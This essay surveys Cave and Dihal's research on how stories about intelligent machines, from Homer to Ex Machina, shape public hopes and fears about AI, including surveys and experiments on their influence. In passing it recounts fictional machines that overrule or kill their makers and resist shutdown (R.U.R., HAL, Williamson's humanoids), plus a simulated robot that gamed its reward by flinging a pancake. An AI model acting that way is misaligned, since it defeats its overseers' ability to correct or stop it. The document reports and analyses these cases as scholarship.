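# Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal on How Stories About Intelligent Machines Shape Views of AI Risk

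## Who are Cave and Dihal, and what history of stories do they trace?

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal study stories about intelligent machines and how they influence what people hope for and fear from artificial intelligence (AI). Cave is a philosopher. According to XPRIZE's *Stephen Cave*, he took a doctorate at Cambridge, joined the British Foreign Office as a policy adviser and diplomat, and wrote a book on immortality. Dihal trained in literature and wrote a doctoral thesis at Oxford on how authors explain quantum physics to adults and children.

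Cave and Dihal worked together for five years at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge research centre that opened in 2016 with £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust. Cave is now its academic director, alongside Rachel Adams as executive director, and co-directs Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, according to the institute's page *Dr Rachel Adams*. Dihal moved to Imperial College London in 2023. She is an associate professor in science communication there and remains an associate fellow of the Cambridge centre, according to Imperial's page *Dr Kanta Dihal*.

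Cave and Dihal make most of their argument in three works. The 2019 paper "Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality" pairs four hopes for AI with four fears. *AI Narratives* (2020), which they edited with the literary scholar Sarah Dillon, is a collection of essays on Western stories. *Imagining AI* (2023) extends the project to the rest of the world.

In 2018 they also announced a book titled *AI: A Mythology*, but it seems not to have come out under that name. Cambridge University Press has published a short, free book by the pair on the "origin myths" of AI, which may well be the old project in a new form. Cave discusses it in *The Mythology of AI with Stephen Cave*, an episode of the podcast The Good Robot that was online by March 2026. He explains there that they now prefer "mythology" to "narratives" because myths are attempts to explain the world that also carry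 values.

### What counts as an AI narrative

The term "AI narrative" is very broad. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a 2018 report that came out of workshops with the Cambridge centre, applies it to portrayals of any machine "to which intelligence has been ascribed". That includes robots, androids, automata and cyborgs, and it covers journalism and science communication as well as novels and films. Homer therefore counts, although the phrase "artificial intelligence" only dates from 1955. But putting a Greek god's metal servants in the same category as a newspaper article on machine learning already partly assumes that they belong together.

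According to the publisher's description of *AI Narratives*, the book's central claim is that the long history of these stories shapes how AI is "developed, deployed, and regulated". The editors word this a little more carefully, writing that narratives "form the backdrop against which AI systems are being developed" and against which people judge the results (quoted in Henrickson's 2020 review of the book).

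Either way, this is a claim about causes, and a history of stories alone cannot establish it. The history can show that a pattern is old and recurring. Whether anyone built, bought or banned a machine because of a story is a separate question, as is whether the stories misrepresent the dangers.

### From Homer to Hoffmann

Cave and Dihal (2018) give their fullest short account of this history in *The automaton chronicles*, an essay for *Nature*. It begins with a rumour about the philosopher René Descartes, whose daughter Francine died of scarlet fever at five. Descartes supposedly had a clockwork copy of her made and took it on a voyage to Sweden in a casket. Suspicious sailors opened the casket, the mechanical child sat up, and the crew threw it into the sea. The tale is probably false, but Cave and Dihal like it because it shows two reactions together. A father hopes to overcome death,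 and the sailors find the result so unnatural that they destroy it.

Cave and Dihal begin their history with the *Iliad*, from the eighth century BC, in which Hephaestus, the disabled god of metalworking, makes thinking, speaking handmaidens out of gold to help him in the forge. Later legend also credited him with making Talos, a bronze giant. In the *Argonautica*, an epic from the third century BC, Talos patrols Crete and throws boulders at invaders. Cave and Dihal see mostly simple hopes in these stories, such as the wish for obedient servants and tireless soldiers.

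Cave and Dihal connect the stories with real Greek skill in mechanics. Citing the classicist Adrienne Mayor, they report that two centuries before the *Argonautica*, the Olympic Games featured a bronze dolphin that leapt and an eagle that appeared to fly. Hero of Alexandria later described a puppet theatre that used falling grain, axles and pulleys to perform a whole tragedy by itself. Genevieve Liveley and Sam Thomas, who wrote the chapter on Homer in *AI Narratives*, add that Homer's machines rank above an oar and below a human being, the same position a slave-owning society gave its slaves.

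In Cave and Dihal's account, Europeans became suspicious of automata during the Middle Ages. Western Europe lost the craft of making them for about a thousand years, while Byzantine and Arab engineers kept it going. Around 850 the Banu Musa brothers, in what is now Iraq, published a book of devices that included a water-powered organ. Europeans came to associate such devices with the "infidel" East. When the craft returned to western Europe in the thirteenth century, it was used to make toys for the rich. The Count of Artois filled the château of Hesdin with mechanical beasts and androids that scolded the guests and sometimes soaked them.

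Darker legends grew up around the same scholars who were reviving natural philosophy. Roger Bacon and Albertus Magnus were each said to have built a bronze head that could answer any question. The legends express a hope for an oracle, but they end with the head destroyed, sometimes by a person who distrusts it. Cave and Dihal read them as warnings against hubris, in which the maker of a mind takes a power that no mortal should have.

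In the eighteenth century, people also came to fear being fooled. Descartes had argued that living bodies work like clockwork, and craftsmen began building machines to imitate them. Jacques de Vaucanson's Digesting Duck of 1739 had more than 400 moving parts in each wing and seemed to eat, drink and defecate, although the droppings were pellets that Vaucanson had loaded beforehand. Wolfgang von Kempelen's chess-playing Mechanical Turk, from 1770, had a person inside. Many people suspected a trick, but according to Cave and Dihal nobody could fully explain it until an article revealed the secret in 1857.

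In E. T. A. Hoffmann's story "The Sandman" (1816), a young man, Nathanael, falls in love with the beautiful Olimpia, discovers that she is an automaton, and kills himself. This is probably the closest link Cave and Dihal draw between a fear and a technology, since audiences had in fact been paying to see machines that deceived them.

### Why Frankenstein belongs in the history

The Royal Society report treats Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) as the model for stories in which "humankind's unnatural creations" rise up against their makers. On a strict reading, the novel is not an AI narrative, because Victor Frankenstein makes his creature from dead flesh. But the plot does not depend on whether the creature is made of flesh or metal. A person makes a being with a mind of its own, by means that seem to break the natural order, and then cannot control it.

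In the *Nature* essay, Cave and Dihal mention the novel only in passing, as a successor to the legends of the bronze heads, and do not link it to any particular invention.

The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov called the fear of such a revolt the "Frankenstein complex". His own robots obey built-in Laws of Robotics, which are supposed to stop them from harming people. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, Dihal warns against taking the Laws as engineering advice, because they are a storytelling device and if they worked perfectly "there would be no story". Other writers also need something to go wrong, so the number of disasters in fiction is a poor guide to how likely disasters are.

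### R.U.R. and the slave revolt

Frankenstein's creature kills a handful of people. The key work about humanity being destroyed by its own products is *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, a 1920 play by the Czech playwright Karel Čapek, first staged in 1921. The New Atlantis' *Machine Morality and Human Responsibility* says Čapek was apparently the first to treat artificial people as an extension of the Industrial Revolution. Mass production enables them to change the whole world.

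The play is set in an island factory that sells artificial workers to every country. Old Rossum, a mad scientist, discovered how to make living beings, and young Rossum turned the method into a business. Froese, in *What is ‘the Secret of Life’?*, reads this succession as the passage from a materialist science to the industrial and military power that grew out of it. The general manager, Harry Domin, promises that robots will do all the work and leave people free to perfect themselves. Helena Glory arrives hoping to liberate the robots and ends up marrying Domin. Over the following years, robots take over human labour, governments arm them as soldiers, and women stop having children.

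Helena gives one robot, Radius, free use of the library because she wants to prove that robots are the equals of humans. But Radius tells her, in dialogue reprinted in the MIT Press Reader's *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word ‘Robot’*, "I don't want any master. I want to be master over others." Helena saves him from the stamping mill, where the factory scraps defective robots, and he later leads the revolt. The robots kill everyone except Alquist, a builder who still works with his hands. But Helena has burned the formula for making robots, and the robots cannot reproduce. At the end of the play, two robots fall in love, and Alquist sends them off as a new Adam and Eve.

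The MIT Press Reader article points out that humanity in Čapek's play was already doomed before Radius did anything, because mechanisation had overtaken basic human traits. The humans had become superfluous before they were killed, though people usually remember the massacre.

The word "robot" comes from Čapek's play *R.U.R.* On the podcast *The Future Of*, the researcher Eleanor Sandry explains that Čapek wanted a name for his unemotional workers and that his brother Josef derived one from *robota*, Czech for forced labour. She adds that the robots are organic. Although "robot" is now the standard word for a thinking metal machine, the play contains no such machine and is closer to *Frankenstein* than its reputation suggests.

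Cave and Dihal connect the 1920 play with the production line, revolution and mechanised warfare. The Russian Revolution had taken place three years earlier, and the First World War had ended two years earlier. Hostility to technology extended well beyond Prague. In *Go to Hell Robots*, a review of a new edition, Eric Trump (2024) sets the play beside a German poem of the period by Kurt Heynicke with the line "Down with technology, down with the machine!"

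Dihal thinks the revolt has an older source than any of this. *Enslaved Minds*, her chapter in the 2020 book, starts from the dream of a life of ease. She argues that throughout history, people who achieved such a life did so by handing the work to an exploited underclass. Machines seemed to offer the same ease without exploiting anyone. Owning a machine that supplies only physical power raises no moral problem. But if a machine has a mind, and its owners buy it, sell it and force it to work, then it is in the position of a slave. Human slaves were right to rebel, and an intelligent machine might be too.

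Dihal develops this argument through *R.U.R.*, Ridley Scott's film *Blade Runner* (1982) and Jo Walton's Thessaly novels (2014–2016). The artificial humans in *Blade Runner* escape from servitude, and in Walton's novels the worker robots of a city modelled on Plato's *Republic* turn out to be conscious. Henrickson quotes her conclusion that the uprising narrative "is not about the technology itself" and reflects "much older accounts of intelligent people being used as tools".

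*R.U.R.* is easy to read as a story about slavery. The word "robot" comes from the Czech for forced labour, the robots are sold as merchandise, and Helena is an abolitionist. The robot Radius fits this reading less well, because he demands to be a master when a slave might ask only to be free, though slave-owners have long feared that slaves would want to rule them.

If robot revolts on stage and screen derive from slave revolts, their popularity is no evidence that real machines will rebel. But this origin doesn't show that machines won't rebel, because a fear can have an old cultural source and still be justified on other grounds. Dihal's moral argument also depends on the machines having minds, which a playwright can simply give them.

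Cave and Dihal make the general point even more strongly in *Why we like a good robot story* (Oxford University Press, 2020), where they write that stories about such machines are "always really stories about ourselves". "Always" seems an overstatement even by their own history, since people who worried about the Mechanical Turk were worried at least partly about the machine itself.

### HAL, Skynet and Ava

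In their *Nature* essay, Cave and Dihal treat rebellion as the most potent fear about AI, one that writers and film-makers since Čapek have retold with each new technology. They link the cold war space race to HAL 9000, the murderous spaceship computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). They link the rise of the internet to Skynet, the defence network that becomes self-aware in the *Terminator* films, and to *The Matrix* (1999), where machines farm humans whose minds live in a simulation. Ava, the android who turns on her makers in *Ex Machina* (2015), came when AI itself was in the headlines.

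Some of these matches are loose. The first *Terminator* film came out in 1984, when hardly anyone outside universities and the military was online, and a computer that controls the weapons looks more like a cold war worry than an internet one.

Cave and Dihal's explanation for why the plot keeps coming back is better than their timeline. They argue that people want machines that can do everything a person can do, and more. A perfect servant or soldier of this kind needs intellect and agency, which would also let it refuse. They describe the wish as one for beings "superhuman in capacity, but subhuman in status". Friendly machines such as C-3PO in *Star Wars* come from the same wish, though their writers leave the tension unexploited. Someone could accept this argument without having read any science fiction, because it concerns what people want from the technology.

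### The 2020 book and its reception

*AI Narratives* has sixteen chapters in two parts. Part one covers antiquity to modernism, era by era, and part two covers modern themes such as cyberpunk, governance and sex robots. The editors limit the book to the English-speaking West.

Besides Dihal's chapter, two others deal directly with danger. Kevin LaGrandeur writes about artificial servants in the Renaissance and, like Cave and Dihal, finds that people endanger "the very dominion we seek" when they build super-powerful servants to exceed their natural limits.

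Gabriel Recchia's chapter uses computational methods to study modern screen stories. An analysis of a dataset of more than 100,000 film subtitles, also discussed at the workshops behind the book, found that control and its loss are a recurring motif in films about AI. Recchia contrasts the haywire circuits and rebellious robots of these films with real systems, which go wrong by doing what their instructions reward. For example, a simulated robot that was supposed to handle a pancake learned to fling it so that it stayed in the air as long as possible. Recchia concludes that popular films inflate implausible fears while "missing genuine risks". This criticism is about the films' accuracy, whereas Dihal's reading would stand even if they had the engineering right.

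Henrickson, reviewing the book in December 2020, praised the chapters for balancing historical context with sharp analysis, recommended them for teaching, and thought the volume opened up a field that scholars had barely explored. Henrickson also complained that the chapters rarely cite one another, keep returning to the same examples, especially *Blade Runner*, and include too little on non-fiction. Cave's own chapter suggests why the lack of non-fiction matters. He finds that supposedly factual books have done much to promote the idea of uploading minds to computers, while novels have treated it more critically.

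Henrickson's most serious objection is that the book always measures machines against people. Its machines are superhuman, slaves, or both, and no chapter deals adequately with machine intelligence that is independent of the human model, so much of the analysis restates what readers already accept. This is a real gap on the subject of danger, because a machine can do harm without resembling a slave or resenting anyone. Apart from Recchia's pancake example, the book has little on that kind of failure.

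## Why does each hope for AI come with a fear?

The 2020 book covers the stories largely by period. A year earlier, in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, Cave and Dihal had sorted them by what people want from intelligent machines and what they dread. They surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works and identified four hopes, each with a parallel fear. They argue that control links each hope to its fear.

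According to Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues in *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025), the works included news articles, literature and films. Cave and Dihal apply the scheme only to stories from the English-speaking West. The abstract of their paper does not explain how they chose the works or decided which category each belonged to. Two scholars who expect hopes and fears to come in pairs may well pick works that contain both, and other readers might sort the same works differently. Using 300 works suggests that Cave and Dihal read widely, but it can't show how common the pattern is.

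### The four pairs

The hopes build on one another. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal explain in *Scary Robots* (2019) that people want to stay alive and healthy, to escape drudgery, and to fill their free time with whatever they enjoy. They also want power over others, to protect this life. In their 2018 *Nature* essay, Cave and Dihal tell stories that fit each pair of hope and fear, though they don't use the four labels.

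Immortality is the hope that AI will greatly lengthen life, for instance through new drugs and personalised medicine. The fear that comes with it is inhumanity, or losing one's human identity in the process and becoming more machine than person. The legend of Descartes's clockwork daughter contains both the hope and the fear, since scarlet fever can't kill her but she isn't human.

The hope for ease, a life free from work, comes with the fear of obsolescence, or becoming redundant. Hephaestus's golden handmaidens bring him only ease, because he is disabled and owns the forge. A smith who worked there for wages might have feared losing his job to them.

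The hope for gratification, that AI will fulfil our desires, comes with the fear of alienation, that people will no longer need each other. In "The Sandman", Nathanael neglects his fiancée, Clara, for the automaton Olimpia, who sits through hours of his poetry without yawning or picking up her knitting.

Dominance is the hope that AI will give power over others, and uprising is the fear that it will turn against its makers. Talos illustrates the hope because he throws his boulders only at the enemies of Crete. The fear appears in HAL 9000, which kills astronauts it is supposed to serve, and in the robots in *R.U.R.*, which turn on nearly everybody.

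### How control turns a hope into its fear

Cave and Dihal think the hopes are unstable. Cave and colleagues quote this line from the 2019 paper: "The conditions required to fulfil each hope also make a dystopian future possible."

The reasoning is roughly that people who want a machine to give them something hard to get, such as a life without chores, have to hand over the task, and the bigger the wish, the more they have to hand over. A machine that only washes dishes leaves most of the work where it was, but one that does all the work has to make decisions its owner used to make. The arrangement looks like the hope while the owner can still direct the machine or take the task back, and like the fear once the owner can't, even if the machine behaves exactly as before.

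Participants in the workshops behind the Royal Society report similarly thought that whether people see AI as good or bad depends a lot on how much control they believe they have over it. The Society's earlier public dialogue on machine learning had the same finding.

Jack Williamson's novelette "With Folded Hands" (1947) shows ease turning into obsolescence. Its hero, Underhill, sells "Mechanicals", unthinking robots that do menial jobs. They make life easier, and people are still in charge. Then a rival shop opens, run by small black robots called humanoids that work for nothing and follow a Prime Directive "to serve and obey and guard men from harm". The humanoids soon replace the police and the bank tellers, and Underhill goes out of business.

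The last part of the directive causes the trouble, because almost anything a person does might hurt somebody. The humanoids therefore supervise everything and forbid whatever looks risky. People who resist get a brain operation that makes them happy. At the end Underhill sits with folded hands, because he has nothing left to do.

The humanoids hate nobody, and they sincerely follow their directive. The problem lies in how their inventor, Sledge, designed them. He had made a discovery that led to a war and destroyed his planet, so he made the humanoids safe from human exploitation. That protection also prevents anyone from stopping them, even Sledge, who tries to destroy them, fails, and has the operation too. The fear follows from his decision to give up control, which he made for a decent reason. Williamson later said that he wrote the story in the shadow of the atomic bomb, but that its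 feeling came from his childhood, when people he loved had overprotected him.

The story also extends beyond its category. It starts with lost jobs and ends with machines ruling over people they have made content, so it includes part of the fear of uprising and a rather grim version of the hope for gratification.

### The paradox of the capable servant

Machines with minds also raise the paradox described in the *Nature* essay, that people want a servant with superhuman abilities but subhuman status. In a Cambridge lecture, Dihal traces the problem to the humanlike qualities, such as autonomy, that people must project onto machines to hope for so much from them.

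Talos is a good example. If he acted only on orders, he would be little more useful than a catapult. To guard Crete alone, he has to tell an invader from a fisherman and decide when to throw rocks. But a giant who can make that judgement can also make it badly, or decide that the king of Crete is the enemy.

The makers could avoid this paradox in two obvious ways, but each gives up part of what they hoped for. They could build a less capable machine, which would be less useful. Or they could treat the machine as an equal, which might remove its reason to rebel, but then they would have a colleague instead of a servant.

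The argument is weakest where it infers that a machine with superhuman abilities would have goals of its own. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but has no goals. Perhaps broader abilities do bring goals, but we can't settle this from stories.

The paradox also explains uprising much better than it explains the other fears. Olimpia never refuses Nathanael anything, which is why a human fiancée seems tiresome beside her. Obsolescence doesn't require a machine to refuse anything either. A robot can do precisely what a factory owner wants and still put the workers out of a job, in which case they have lost control to the owner rather than to the robot.

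So "control" in this scheme covers both people's control over machines and the control that some people have over others because they own the machines. Inhumanity doesn't fit either meaning very well, because a person who replaces one body part after another may be in control throughout and still become something they didn't want to be.

### Asking the British public

Cave and colleagues tested the scheme in a survey of 1,078 people in the UK. The market research agency GfK ran the survey for the BBC using an online panel, and the researchers weighted the answers to represent the country. Only the 85% of respondents who had heard of AI answered further questions about it.

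In the survey, the researchers first asked people how they would describe AI to a friend. Of the answers, 42% referred to computers doing things like learning or deciding, more than the researchers had expected, and 25% mentioned robots. Although they were asked only for a description, 7.7% of respondents expressed anxiety, often in a word or two, such as "creepy".

The researchers then gave everyone a definition of AI and showed them eight statements in random order, one for each hope and each fear. Respondents marked the ones they had heard before, then scored each statement from 1 to 10 on two scales, one from concerned to excited and the other from unlikely to likely. In the table, scores of 1 to 3 count as concerned or unlikely, and scores of 8 to 10 as excited or likely.

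| Narrative | What the statement described | Had heard of it | Excited | Concerned | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality | Medicine that lets us live forever | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% | 28% |
| Inhumanity | Enhanced bodies, more machine than human | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% | 30% |
| Ease | Computers doing more everyday tasks | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% | 5% |
| Obsolescence | Over-reliance, and no need for humans in jobs or relationships | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% | 12% |
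| Gratification | A perfect friend who meets every desire | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% | 26% |
| Alienation | People preferring AI's company to each other's | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% | 25% |
| Dominance | Smarter weapons and a stronger military | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% | 7% |
| Uprising | Computers becoming more powerful than us | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% | 16% |

Only ease and immortality excited more people than they worried. Cave and Dihal had also classed dominance and gratification as hopes, but 34% of respondents were concerned about dominance and 17% were excited, while 30% were concerned about gratification and 11% were excited. For each of gratification, ease and immortality, more than half of the respondents were in neither group.

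Cave and colleagues also published average scores, but these don't fit the percentages well. They report an average of 7 for immortality, which would require nearly everyone in the middle range to have chosen its top score. The percentages are probably more reliable. They also write that "most" respondents thought ease, dominance, obsolescence and uprising were likely, although none of the four reached 50%.

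In answer to the last main question, 61.8% of respondents disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. Some thought they were too old for anyone to listen to them, and some thought the technology would advance whatever anyone did. Others said that nobody had asked them, or that they lacked the expertise. They blamed companies, scientists and governments. This feeling of powerlessness was unrelated to which of the eight narratives people had heard.

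This is a complaint about other people's control. It suggests that somebody could trust engineers to keep machines obedient and still worry, because the machines would obey someone else. Cave and colleagues similarly suggest, when discussing dominance, that respondents may not identify with "their" military or feel any control over what it does.

### What the survey shows about the pairs

Cave and colleagues see two signs in the results that the hopes and fears really are paired. First, people had heard of the two halves of a pair about equally often, as with ease (53%) and obsolescence (55%), and gratification (16%) and alienation (20%). The match is looser for dominance (30%) and uprising (44%). Second, respondents worried about gratification, which surprised the researchers because they had worded the statement to sound wholly positive. They infer that many respondents reacted to the scenario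 itself rather than its cheerful wording.

The evidence for this is thin. The researchers never showed respondents each hope paired with its fear, and the published figures are totals for each statement, so they can't show whether the same person connected the two. Some respondents may have found a machine that is "ready to meet our every desire" unpleasant in itself.

The result for ease is harder to reconcile with the researchers' reading. Ease worried 13% of respondents, the lowest share of all, while obsolescence worried 51%, the joint highest. If people had recognized the fear behind the hopeful framing, ease should have worried them about as much as obsolescence did.

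But the wording of the statements weakens that objection too. The ease statement described an easier daily life, which is much less than the life free from work in the original scheme, while the immortality statement described living forever. Cave and colleagues note that statements about gradual change scored higher on recognition and likelihood than extreme ones. So respondents rated ease as far more likely than immortality partly because the ease statement described a smaller change.

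The survey statements for two of the fears were poorly worded. The researchers admit that, through an oversight, the obsolescence statement mentioned relationships and socialising as well as jobs, so it overlapped with alienation. Each worried 51% of respondents, and it is impossible to tell how much of the worry about obsolescence was about work. The uprising statement was only that computers might become "more powerful than us", so the 45% who were concerned were not necessarily expecting a revolt like the one in the *Terminator* films.

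Sartori and Bocca, in *Minding the gap(s)* (2022), asked 5,391 students and staff at the University of Bologna about reworded versions of the statements. Their sample is much larger but doesn't represent Italy, since 77% were under 30. They also classed everyone as either excited or concerned, which raises the percentages, but the order is still informative. Ease, which they call freedom, worried only 25% of women and 21% of men. Gratification came next, at 55% and 52%. Immortality, which Britons had narrowly liked, worried 77% of women and 64% of men, and dominance worried more than three-quarters of both.

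In Bologna, three of the four hopes worried more than half of the respondents. This supports the claim that people feel uneasy about supposedly good futures, but it doesn't show that each hope frightens people because of the particular fear Cave and Dihal attach to it. Sartori and Bocca also changed the uprising statement to say that computers might no longer need human control, which is closer to the original idea. The revised statement worried 90% of women and 81% of men, though only 29% and 18% thought it likely within 15 years.

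### Do the eight categories still fit?

The British survey came out almost four years before ChatGPT, and it offered people only the eight narratives that Cave and Dihal had already picked. Moreira and colleagues instead asked 330 Americans, chosen to match the country by age, sex, ethnicity and politics, to write down their own hopes and fears, then sorted the answers into themes. They cite Cave and Dihal but don't use the eight categories, so matching their themes to those categories is a matter of judgement.

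Some of the old categories still fit the responses well. Lost jobs, by far the most common theme with 144 mentions, plainly belong under obsolescence. The hope that AI will take over repetitive tasks, with 65 mentions, belongs under ease. Respondents also feared that AI would get out of control, which fits under uprising if uprising doesn't have to mean a revolt. Advances in medicine and other social services had 74 mentions, but people mostly wanted cures and better diagnoses, a much more modest wish than immortality.

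Other answers have no obvious place in the scheme. Irresponsible use of AI, including crime, surveillance and exploitation by companies and governments, had 66 mentions. Misinformation had 55, mostly about deepfakes, including imitations of loved ones' voices. Other studies also find concerns that the scheme doesn't clearly cover. In *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), a survey of more than 1,200 Americans, respondents rated their concern from 1 to 7. Influence on elections averaged 5.34 and being manipulated into giving up information 5.26, well above threats to jobs (4.56) and robots becoming sentient (4.42). *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, lists privacy, for which the scheme has no category, as a main concern alongside job losses and loss of control.

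In all of these fears, people use AI against other people. Cave and Dihal's scheme views dominance from the position of whoever holds the power, so it pairs dominance with the fear that the machine will turn on its owner. But most people don't own the machine. When a scammer uses a cloned voice to empty someone's bank account, the AI is doing what its user wants. For the victim, the fear that naturally goes with someone else's dominance is being dominated, and the scheme would probably need a ninth category to include it.

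The fear of inhumanity is more common than its 13% recognition in 2019 would suggest, but it has changed. Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, surveyed 1,005 American adults in July 2025 and found that they shared experts' concerns about AI's effects on empathy, deep thinking, self-identity and human agency. On identity and purpose in life, 42% expected AI to have a negative effect and 9% a positive one. Cave and Dihal had linked the loss of one's humanity to the hope of living forever in a body that is mostly machine. These respondents expect to lose something similar by letting a computer do their thinking, so their fear accompanies the hope for ease rather than immortality.

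## Do the stories change beliefs and policy, and do they mislead?

Many of people's fears about AI resemble the plots of films, but that doesn't show that the films caused them. Someone can worry about losing a job to a machine without having heard of Čapek. To show influence, researchers need to know what people read or watch and whether their views change afterwards.

### How a story might reach policy

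In its 2018 report on AI narratives, the Royal Society states that both fictional and non-fictional stories "have real-world effects" and describes three ways these effects occur.

Most people know little about how AI works, so they base their expectations of it on the applications they use and the stories they hear. If the stories are too optimistic, developers may over-promise, and the public may lose confidence when the technology disappoints. If the stories cause unfounded fear, people may reject useful systems, or argue about humanoid robots while ignoring biased decision-making software.

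Policymakers may also respond to a story, either because voters care about it or because they believe it themselves. A frightening story might lead them to regulate too heavily or spend time on rules for a danger that never arrives, while a hopeful one could lead them to leave an industry unregulated for too long. Stories may also draw research funding to the fields they feature, at the expense of other fields.

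All of this is plausible, but it comes from discussions among invited experts. The same report lists studies that were still needed, including a large survey of how science fiction influences AI researchers.

*Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), the Royal Society's announcement of the report, calls for more varied portrayals "to secure public confidence in the potential of the technology". That aim is sensible only if the technology deserves the confidence, and studying stories cannot establish whether it does.

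### Why frightening stories prevail

The Royal Society report says there are so many frightening stories mainly because of drama and money. Conflict holds people's attention, and a story about a perfect world is dull. Films are also expensive, so studios prefer projects that resemble past successes. Lana Wachowski, who co-directed *The Matrix*, complained that "originality cannot be economically modelled". The sixth *Terminator* film was due in 2019, 35 years after the first. Hurried news editors also use familiar images, and many in Britain illustrate discussions of AI safety with the Terminator.

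Newspaper articles may be less gloomy than their pictures. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites an analysis in which *New York Times* coverage of AI was consistently more optimistic than pessimistic.

Fear isn't always harmful, either. One of the workshops behind the Royal Society report looked at nuclear power. Images of mushroom clouds and fear of radiation influenced regulation, and some participants thought this had partly helped, because it encouraged the industry to build a focus on safety into its culture. Hopeful stories also did harm. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, promised electricity "too cheap to meter", and people were still citing the promise decades later as an example of hype.

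But people feared nuclear technology because of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and later because of accidents such as Chernobyl. The case is decent evidence that fear can make an industry safer, but much weaker evidence that fear from a film can do the same.

### What viewers take from films

Many people have seen the films. Kelley and colleagues cite a 2016 CBS News survey in which 19% of respondents had seen none of several AI films, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. In another survey they cite, 58% said they got information about AI from films, television and social media, but because that figure includes social media, it is hard to tell how many people meant films.

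In the 2019 British survey, only 14 respondents mentioned fiction when asked what AI is, six of them naming *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*. Cave and colleagues say this is too few to support a conclusion. The low number isn't evidence against fiction's influence either, because the question wasn't about where people got their ideas.

Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter ran a more direct test, which they published in 2018 and describe on the political science site Good Authority. Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons were calling them "killer robots", and the weapons' supporters accused them of scaring the public with science fiction. Young and Carpenter surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and tested whether the phrase "killer robots" changed their answers. They also asked half the sample first about the science fiction films and shows they had seen and then about the weapons,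 and asked the other half in the reverse order.

Neither the phrase nor the reminder of science fiction made a significant difference overall. People who had seen a lot of science fiction opposed the weapons more, especially after the reminder. But the researchers couldn't control who had watched what, and keen viewers may differ from other people in ways unrelated to films. When respondents explained their fears in their own words, most gave moral or tactical reasons, and only a few mentioned science fiction.

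*It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports stronger effects. In three experiments, dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence, but there was no evidence that the stories reduced political trust. So fiction can change attitudes, though not necessarily the ones critics expect. These experiments concerned politics rather than AI.

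Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, looked for a subtler effect by interviewing 60 undergraduates in Budapest who were not studying science or engineering. They interviewed half in 2021–2022 and half in 2024–2025. They asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI, however unlikely, and asked separately what the student actually expected.

The students interviewed found it easy to describe bad futures. About a third of them used a film as shorthand, as in "Like the Matrix!", and left the interviewer to fill in the rest. Their descriptions of good futures were short and vague, with better healthcare and less dangerous work. Students didn't usually treat the films as predictions, but they thought milder versions of the same problems could be real.

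Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "imagination gap" and attribute it to a lack of hopeful stories. They may be right, but their interviews can't rule out the simpler explanation that students and screenwriters both find it hard to say anything interesting about a world where nothing goes wrong.

### What AI researchers read

Stories could also matter by reaching the fairly small number of people who build AI. Sarah Dillon, who co-edited *AI Narratives*, and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed 20 AI researchers in the UK about their leisure reading. In the resulting paper, *What AI researchers read*, which they describe as a pilot study, they found that literature plays a role in research focus, career choice, community formation, science communication, ethical thinking, and imagining the societies that the research could lead to.

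Dillon (2022), in *Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you*, reports that one researcher named Asimov's robot stories as a key reason for wanting to go into cognitive robotics. Another said William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* made his team think about a cooler interface for its network technology but didn't give them their research ideas. A major British research centre named two communal areas after Asimov and Iain M. Banks, and one researcher took this as a sign that she should read them.

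Dillon writes that claims of a story directly influencing an invention are "actually very rare" and often turn out to be apocryphal. Arthur C. Clarke proposed the communications satellite in a 1945 letter to the magazine *Wireless World*, though his fiction often gets the credit.

Looser inspiration is easier to find. *Echoes of myth and magic in the language of Artificial Intelligence* quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as saying that after Asimov's story "Runaround" came out in 1942, "I never stopped thinking about how minds might work". People may exaggerate the importance of a favourite book when they look back, and 20 interviews can't show how common any of this is. Still, fiction seems to draw some people into the field and give them things to talk about, without determining what they build.

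### Do stories about extinction distract from present harms?

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Many critics complain that stories about it distract people from harms that AI is already causing. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a *Nature* editorial that described such stories as "fearmongering" and called for serious discussion of "actual risks" instead. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* had a similar worry. One pointed out that superintelligence isn't necessarily the greatest risk just because thought experiments about it are easy to talk about.

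Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint in three online experiments with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ only in content.

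The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for multiple tests. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment. People thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

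This is good evidence against the idea that frightened readers forget about bias and job losses. But the participants read news headlines rather than fiction, and read them only once. We also can't tell from the experiments whether governments get distracted. A minister may care about both extinction and welfare algorithms, but her time is limited, so working on extinction leaves less of it for welfare algorithms.

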